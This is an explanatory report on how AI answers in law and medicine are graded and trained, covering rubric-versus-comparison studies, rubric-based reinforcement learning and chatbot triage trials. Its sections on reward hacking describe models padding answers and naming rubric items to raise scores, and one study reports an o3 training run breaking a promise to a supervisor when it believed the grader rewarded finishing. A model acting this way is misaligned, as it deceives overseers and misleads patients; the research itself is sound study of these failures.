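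The graders were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues measured success in two ways. The win rate, which is based on single judgements, is the share of pairs in which a lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it the higher rubric score. Equal scores count as half a win. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

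To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task into one ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended ranking. A perfect match scores 1, a ranking with two neighbouring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a reversed ranking scores −1. The researchers then averaged the scores over the 30 tasks.

Combining rubric scores only requires an average for each level. For comparisons, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength and assumes that:

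chance that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If the excellent answers beat the good ones in two-thirds of comparisons, for example, their strength is about 0.69 higher.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

### Why the rank correlation and win rate look so different

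Comparison almost always worked and rubrics almost always failed when the measure was rank correlation. When the measure was win rate, comparison was moderately better, but neither method did especially well. Most of the difference comes from combining many lawyers' judgements.

An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer had an independent 67% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of the 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. If each had a 54% chance, a majority would choose it only about 64% of the time. A 13-point difference in how often individual lawyers choose the higher level therefore becomes a difference of about 29 points in how often the majority does.

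The results were close to this. The combined comparisons put 82 of 90 pairs of levels (91%) in the intended order, while the combined rubric scores did so for 51 (57%). The rank correlation widens this gap because, with only three levels, one swap lowers the correlation by 0.5.

The relevant figure depends on how many lawyers will judge. A developer with 17 opinions on every task can expect a dependable ranking from comparisons. The win rate is more relevant to a partner who asks one colleague which of two memos is better, and it suggests that the colleague will miss the intended choice about a third of the time.

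Extra graders help only if their errors are random. Rubric scores from more lawyers would converge on what the rubric rewards, which may not be the quality the researchers intended to measure. On about three-quarters of the criteria, two answers from different levels received the same points. The rubrics date from 2024, and a recent model told to write an "intermediate" answer may still meet most of their criteria.

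The time saved also depends on the number of answers. Three answers require three scores or three comparisons, so comparison takes less than half as long. Ten answers require ten scores, which would take about 47 minutes, or 45 comparisons, which would take about 86 minutes. Researchers can skip many of the comparisons, but the results are then somewhat less precise. However, the times for rubrics don't include the work of writing them.

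### Did the lawyers reward quality or length?

The most serious doubt about JudgmentBench is that the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the compared pairs. A grader who ignored the law and always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher-level answer almost every time.

In half of the pairs, one answer was at least 596 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, the extra words alone would take more than two minutes to read, yet the median comparison took less than two. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read every answer in full each time, but many of them must still have skimmed.

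To investigate, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and took 300 pairs of answers that these lawyers had already judged. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had Opus rewrite the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, in percentage points:

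- before the change: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the change: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

These equations give L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, though the plausible range is wide, from about 44% to 94%. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

That is only three points above the rubrics' win rate of 54.2%, so much of comparison's apparent advantage may come from answer length. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because longer answers may score better on rubrics too, and the repeat included fewer lawyers and no pairs of good and intermediate answers.

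A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias either. A thorough memo needs space to cover exceptions and risks, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they grew. The experiment can't separate useful length from padding. HealthBench had the same problem with rubrics and deducted points for length. Researchers who use comparisons could instead give lawyers answers of similar length, to test more directly whether they recognise better legal work.

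### What counts as better legal work

The intended order is open to question. In JudgmentBench, an "excellent" answer is one a model wrote when told to be excellent. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic, but no panel of lawyers confirmed the order of the answers. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real memos are often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. In a follow-up with mixed qualities, comparing answers still beat using rubrics by a similar margin, but the only grader was a model, GPT-5.4.

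The most experienced lawyers chose the intended answer least often. The seven with at least 20 years in practice chose it in 55.7% of comparisons, while the three with three years or less chose it in 74.6%. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but senior lawyers could also be applying different standards from those in the prompt, such as preferring short memos. If so, a grader who disagrees with the intended order isn't always making a mistake.

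Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. It may be a better judge of legal writing, but it may also share the older Claude model's standard of excellence or favor longer answers.

The lawyers also disagreed with one another. Among those who compared the same levels on the same task, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, and any two lawyers agreed in only 55.3%. Agreement was low partly because they usually saw different answers from each level. If each lawyer independently chose the higher level 67% of the time, two would agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), close to the observed rate. The lawyers therefore seem to have shared little beyond a modest preference for the higher level. GDPval reports higher agreement, 71%, but its experts were judging the same pieces of work.

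Rubrics did not produce close agreement either. When several lawyers happened to score the same answer with the rubric, their reliability was 0.44, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. PRBench's experts reached a kappa of 0.589 when scoring individual criteria.

Benchmark designers have begun to account for this disagreement in their tests. LegalBench2, released in September 2026, treats legal quality as contested. Nagl and colleagues argue that a legal answer has a range of plausible marks rather than a single true one. Testing on this basis means collecting several opinions on each answer and reporting how much they differ.

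### What rubrics still offer

A comparison shows which answer an expert prefers, but not whether either is good enough to use. Suppose two chatbots advise the dismissed employee on her $80,000 settlement offer, and neither mentions that her deadline for going to court is a week away. A lawyer could sensibly prefer one answer, and the employee could still lose her claim by following it. If the lawyer graded the answers with a rubric that included the deadline, both would lose points.

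Rubrics also help researchers find out what went wrong. When GPT-5.4 graded JudgmentBench's answers with the rubrics, it ranked the levels worse than chance. The separate criteria revealed why:

| Average points from GPT-5.4 | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 gave better answers more credit but also took more points off them for faults such as irrelevant material. Without these deductions, it scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so the problem was mainly in how the model applied them. The researchers could not have traced this error from a list of preferences.

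Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons. It would make sense to start with a short rubric, limited to errors that would make an answer unsafe to rely on, and then have several lawyers compare the answers that pass. The rubric would catch the missed deadline, and the lawyers could judge qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as whether an argument is persuasive. JudgmentBench didn't test this combination, but its tasks, answers and judgements are public, so other researchers can try new rubrics on the same material.

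## Training models on expert checklists

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. Reinforcement learning has improved language models most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) extends this approach to questions without a single right answer by using the rubric score as the reward. It treats a right-or-wrong check as a rubric with one criterion.

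### From a rubric to a reward

The model writes several answers to the same question, usually eight or sixteen. A grader model scores each answer on every criterion, and the weighted total becomes that answer's reward. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

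Suppose a model writes two answers for the pacemaker patient who is deciding about an anticoagulant, and the grader uses the rubric from the HealthBench example:

| Criterion | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the bleeding risk (10 points) | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about earlier strokes (7) | Yes | No |
| Explains that atrial fibrillation can occur without symptoms (5) | No | Yes |
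| Tells her to start the drug without seeing a doctor (−8) | No | Yes |
| Reward | 17/22 = 0.77 | 7/22 = 0.32 |
| Difference from the average of 0.55 | +0.23 | −0.23 |

Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The reward is a single number for the whole answer, so the model gets no direct signal about which sentences raised it. Everything in the first answer becomes slightly more likely, including its tone and length. The model needs thousands of questions to learn which habits regularly raise the score.

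Gunjal and colleagues compared this method with training in which the grader gives each answer one overall rating. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that the rubric reward produced a substantial relative improvement on HealthBench. But the medical training data consisted mainly of exam-style questions, according to *ClinAlign* (2026). Realistic questions need rubrics from physicians, and HealthBench's rubrics took 262 physicians 11 months.

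### Health-SCORE: 29 criteria for many questions

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid writing a new rubric for every question. Many of HealthBench's criteria apply the same principle to different cases. One criterion might penalize an invented laboratory result and another an invented symptom, but both require the model to keep to the facts it was given.

The Optum AI researchers used HealthBench's 477 conversations about health data, which include tasks such as writing a clinical note. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, experts corrected the groups, and each group became one reusable criterion, for a final list of 29. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments to groups and reached a kappa of 0.9.

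A model then rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is to a new question and keeps the relevant ones, 11.5 on average. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.345 with the selected criteria but only 0.051 with all 29.

The reward is the number of desirable criteria an answer meets minus the number of undesirable ones it meets, divided by the total number of criteria. All criteria count equally, unlike in HealthBench, so missing a life-threatening condition lowers the reward as much as leaving out the headings of a clinical note.

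Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues tested the trained models on conversations kept out of training, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers against the physicians' original rubrics. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 when trained with Health-SCORE, 0.321 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and 0.278 with a single instruction to be helpful and follow the user's request. The researchers describe Health-SCORE's results as competitive with training on the physicians' own rubrics. Health-SCORE also did best of the methods they compared on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test with its own rubrics.

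In one example, a user asked for a clinical note about a child's ear infection. Before training, the larger Qwen3-32B added examination findings that the user had not mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. After training, it kept to the facts and scored 0.82. Training also shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 364. This may be partly because one of the 29 criteria is that answers should avoid redundant detail, but training on the physicians' rubrics also shortened answers, to 425 tokens.

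The main test is not entirely independent of the training. The researchers seem to have derived the 29 criteria partly from the rubrics they later tested on. The 500 assignments were 10% of the total, so the total was about 5,000, roughly the number of criteria in all 477 conversations. But such general criteria reveal little about any one conversation, and the overlap can't explain the gains on CSEDB.

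A model's rubric score can also rise simply because it has information about what the physicians were looking for. When the researchers put the selected criteria in GPT-5's prompt, without any training, its score for awareness of context rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Asking a patient for missing information is useful, but GPT-5 could evidently do it already.

### How models game a checklist

A rubric rewards a model only for qualities that are listed in it and that the grader can detect. An answer can therefore score higher just by being longer, and one that lists every possible diagnosis will probably include the right one. Advice to see a doctor can earn points whether or not the patient needs one. Researchers call it reward hacking when training strengthens such habits without improving the answers.

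Under the pacemaker rubric, a reply that tells the woman to start the drug without seeing a doctor can still outscore a cautious one. Training would then make the dangerous reply more likely, unless another answer in the group made the same points without that instruction.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on 12,519 medical questions with machine-written rubrics. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged its answers.

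Some of the gains came from grading errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The grader typically gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, the share of such errors stayed between 15% and 21%.

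But the stronger grader did not solve the problem. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It also made the answers 2.8 times as long.

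Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually reward. In their rubrics, about 90% of the points were for including something, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, at about 76% and 23%, which may be one reason Health-SCORE's answers did not grow longer. Health-SCORE also covered a narrower set of tasks and did not compare answers without a rubric.

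### When HealthBench scores rise and answers get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that the same training can raise a model's score on one set of physician-written criteria and lower it on another. Training Qwen3-4B on machine-written medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the 34 consensus criteria, which cover important behaviours such as referring emergencies clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at the main HealthBench score would have concluded that the training had worked.

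One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with more than 1,600 words (10,890 characters) and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

To see what affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer with both changes could therefore score higher than the original. Recommending a needless high-risk test barely changed the reward.

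Models also earn minor points more easily. Ismail and colleagues had clinicians grade three leading models on five difficult cases. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The sample contained just ten trivial criteria, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a reward that adds up points would let a model improve on the easy criteria first.

The size of the decline in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* depends heavily on which model did the grading. On the consensus criteria, scores fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main grader, about 19 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 8 with a third model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another. All three graders found a decline, which is more convincing than any single estimate of its size.

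These experiments trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives short replies on HealthBench and still meets nearly all the consensus criteria, so whatever rewards OpenAI used to train it did not produce this kind of failure.

### Attempts to fix the reward

The trained Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 11,700 characters, so OpenAI's length adjustment would easily have revealed the problem. Halving the maximum length during training, the obvious remedy, made answers 42% shorter but hardly any better.

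They had more success changing how the points add up. Their method, ProRubric, sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer gets no credit for recognizing an emergency if it presents the situation as non-urgent, however many warning signs it lists. In a separate experiment, they added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the model's response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

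| Training of Qwen3-4B | Question-specific rubrics | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary reward, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary reward plus the added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric plus the added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to adding up points, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics omit. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points, adding the missing criterion recovered 8.2, and combining the two gave the best result. But every version trained with a rubric reward still did worse on the consensus criteria than the untrained model.

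Another option is to use the rubric only to choose good examples for the model to imitate. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way on a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts. Its score on the consensus criteria rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score also rose. However, its score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. Imitation gives the model less opportunity to discover tricks that exploit the grader, which may explain why it avoided the collapse.

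Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, instead changed the reward to penalize unnecessary and incorrect sentences. Their method, FORK, combines coverage, the weighted share of the rubric that an answer meets, with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct:

reward = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

An answer that covers 90% of the rubric with 20% precision receives a reward of 0.33, while an answer with 70% on both receives 0.70. Padding therefore lowers the reward unless it adds enough coverage.

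With the ordinary reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 3.1% of the time on medical questions from the same dataset, and 7.1% on HealthBench. With FORK, the figures were 68.0% and 74.1%. Average length fell from 9,195 to 3,533 characters, while coverage fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%.

FORK still depends on the rubric, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric's writer forgot to mention a dangerous drug interaction, a sentence warning about it would lower the answer's precision, so FORK would discourage the sort of addition that a good physician might make.

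Models judged all of these comparisons. None of the studies had clinicians review the trained models' answers, and none tested law or finance. Human reviewers might notice medical errors that the model judges missed. They might also be more forgiving of long answers, which the lawyers in JudgmentBench often preferred.

### Learning to side with the grader

A model can learn that long answers score well without having any notion of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a more general tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. They studied several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

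Good behaviour alone isn't enough to detect this tendency, because a model that acts to please its grader and one that shares its developers' aims behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

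In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish a coding task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of attempts in which each version broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
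| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. In tests of coding style, the model similarly came to follow the grader's preferences increasingly over those of users or developers, but its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader. Højmark and colleagues did not test models in medicine or law, or models trained on experts' rubrics. If a medical model had the same tendency, its answers on a test it recognized might not reliably predict what it would tell a patient.

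None of the studies of rubric training followed patients or clients to see whether a rubric-trained model left them better off. An easy first step would be to show clinicians answers from the same model before and after training, without saying which were which. Finding out whether the training helps patients would require randomly assigning them to one version or the other and recording their outcomes.

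## The Oxford study: correct models, unhelped users

A chatbot can answer correctly and still leave the user no better informed. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how often this happens. Between August and October 2024, their Oxford-led team asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care to seek and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

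The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group.

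### Two sets of doctors

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and added irrelevant details. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance.

Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Their lists always included the intended condition, so the descriptions were clear enough for a doctor. The researchers merged the four lists into one reference list per scenario. Scoring was generous, because an answer with one match counted as correct even if it also included wrong guesses.

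The reference standard for the level of care depends more on the scenarios' writers, who kept revising until they agreed. Doctors would disagree more about many real cases.

### Better alone than with a user

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios directly, with no participant in between.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
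| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | over 40% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The figure for how often the control group named a relevant condition comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of roughly 45%. People with a chatbot therefore did worse than people with a search engine, on a question the chatbots could answer almost perfectly by themselves.

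Participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models were also less accurate on this task, averaging 56.3% on their own. Even if every user had described the scenario perfectly and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten would have chosen the wrong level of care.

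### Where the right answer disappeared

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, that is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models had the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more of the loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

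To study the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow replies. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency line.

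The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces two conversations about the life-threatening bleed around the brain. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room. The other participant described similar symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency department.

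Bean commented that very small words had made very big differences. To a doctor, though, "suddenly" is an important word, because sudden onset is a main warning sign of a bleed. The first participant had no reason to know that. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, and GPT-4o could have too. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light called for urgent advice, since it can also mean meningitis.

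The second loss came from how participants used the replies. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Someone who copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time under the study's scoring, twice as often as the participants were.

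Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users listed the fewest of them. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident. Medical training doesn't fully solve the problem, since the physicians in the NOHARM study also left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two quicker tests would have predicted the result. One was a set of 236 MedQA exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer for the matching scenario.

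MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they did not show where users would have most trouble. If they had, the test could have been useful despite being too easy. Chance may explain part of the weak correlation, since some conditions had very few questions, such as six on tinnitus and ten on the bleed around the brain.

The other test replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which was told to use plain language, keep messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

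The simulated patients also behaved far more uniformly than real participants. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each pairing of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real participants did only about 20 to 33 points better in the pairings where all ten succeeded than in those where all ten failed, with wide margins of error. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relationship with the real ones.

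A likely reason is that a language model playing a patient can pick out the symptoms that matter and take in the whole reply, the two steps where real people went wrong. Researchers could make simulated patients vaguer or more forgetful, but they would first need data from real people to know by how much.

### What a grader cannot see

A grader who read the full scenarios and the models' answers would have correctly found a relevant condition in about 95% of the answers. The failures happened outside that text, when users decided what to tell the models and, later, what to believe. Graders with more expertise, or who agreed more closely, would still have missed the problem.

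Rubrics can cover part of the first loss, because some of HealthBench's criteria reward asking the user for a missing fact. But a score for a single reply can't show whether they would answer the question or stop reading before reaching it.

Methods that score only the reply cannot detect the second loss. A reply that lists four possible conditions can earn the same points for including the right one as a reply that names it alone, but the list leaves the reader with a harder choice. Researchers have to ask readers what they think is wrong after reading the reply and what they plan to do. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior author Adam Mahdi compares such testing with the clinical trials that new medicines need.

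### Older models and invented symptoms

OpenAI has since retired the model in the study. A spokesperson quoted in The Star said that current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Mahdi told Science News that the models already had the medical knowledge and that the problem was their interaction with people. The results support this for identifying conditions, where perfect knowledge would have added only about five points. More follow-up questions could help, though, because they are a form of interaction. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP on the research team replies that triage studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

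The participants were also not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told The New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A participant paid £2.25 has little reason to read carefully, and can't answer a follow-up question if the scenario doesn't contain the answer. A sick person can usually answer it, but may be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants and to give every group the same task. They recommend more realistic tests once models succeed on the invented cases.

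The control group worked from the same invented cases, so the artificial setup can explain the chatbot users' worse results only if it hampers a conversation more than it hampers a web search. That is possible, because people using a search engine don't have to answer questions.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use these tools because care is often expensive or hard to get. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), he calls their advice substantially better than nothing. The Oxford results are compatible with that view because no group went without help, and even the control group had the internet.

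### Chatbots that ask questions first

A Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of invented symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked questions to draw out more information. For participants who also reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four versions that asked questions were 27.6% more accurate on average. All five used Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gain came from the interview, not a newer model.

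More recent models still don't reliably ask questions before giving advice. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues chose three models to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In July 2026, they tested each model on four scripted patients who began with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient at first mentioned only vomiting and possible food poisoning, and later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. That suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

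A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to none, but even then only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient the decisive question, about illness or medication. Four cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found*, the physician Bobby Dubois similarly reports that when he made up symptoms for ChatGPT, it asked him nothing until he told it to.

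In a larger test, the newest models got middling scores for how they questioned patients. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, had 20 models talk to simulated patients who differed in traits such as how willingly they disclosed information. The health score measures how much of a list of expected questions a model covered. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.9 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 59.0 and GPT-6 Luna 39.7. MiniMax M3 came first with 62.3, although it had the lowest average across the five fields compared, so skill at questioning patients seems partly separate from general ability. But these patients were simulated too, so the scores may not predict how the models would do with real ones.

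Together, these studies suggest that the first loss can shrink if the chatbot interviews the user, and that leading models in 2026 still don't do this consistently by default. None of the studies measured what users concluded, so they don't establish whether the whole gap between models and their users has narrowed. Syfrah describes a trial (NCT07250516) designed to measure this by comparing laypeople who use the Chinese model DeepSeek with others who use a search engine.

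### ChatGPT Health with complete information

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days, without human users. They wrote 60 short cases, half of which included findings such as blood results. They ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Three physicians set the right level of urgency. For half of the cases only one level was acceptable:

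| Right level of urgency | Responses | ChatGPT Health chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses, or 52%, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. News reports led with the 52% figure, but it comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recognized the emergency in all 128 responses.

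A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a man with suicidal thoughts described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. This finding is harder to explain by the choice of illnesses.

Other models also misjudge urgency in tests. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. In a study of breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. A model's stated confidence gives little warning of these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*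 (2026), chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, all with high confidence.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the ChatGPT Health test was misleading because its design did not reflect how health conversations usually go. The company also said the tool is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, according to Digital Health Insights. The test did require the model to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a system that makes errors when given clear, complete information is unlikely to do better with the information patients usually provide.

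Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format. On the four emergency cases, the error rate depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
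|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

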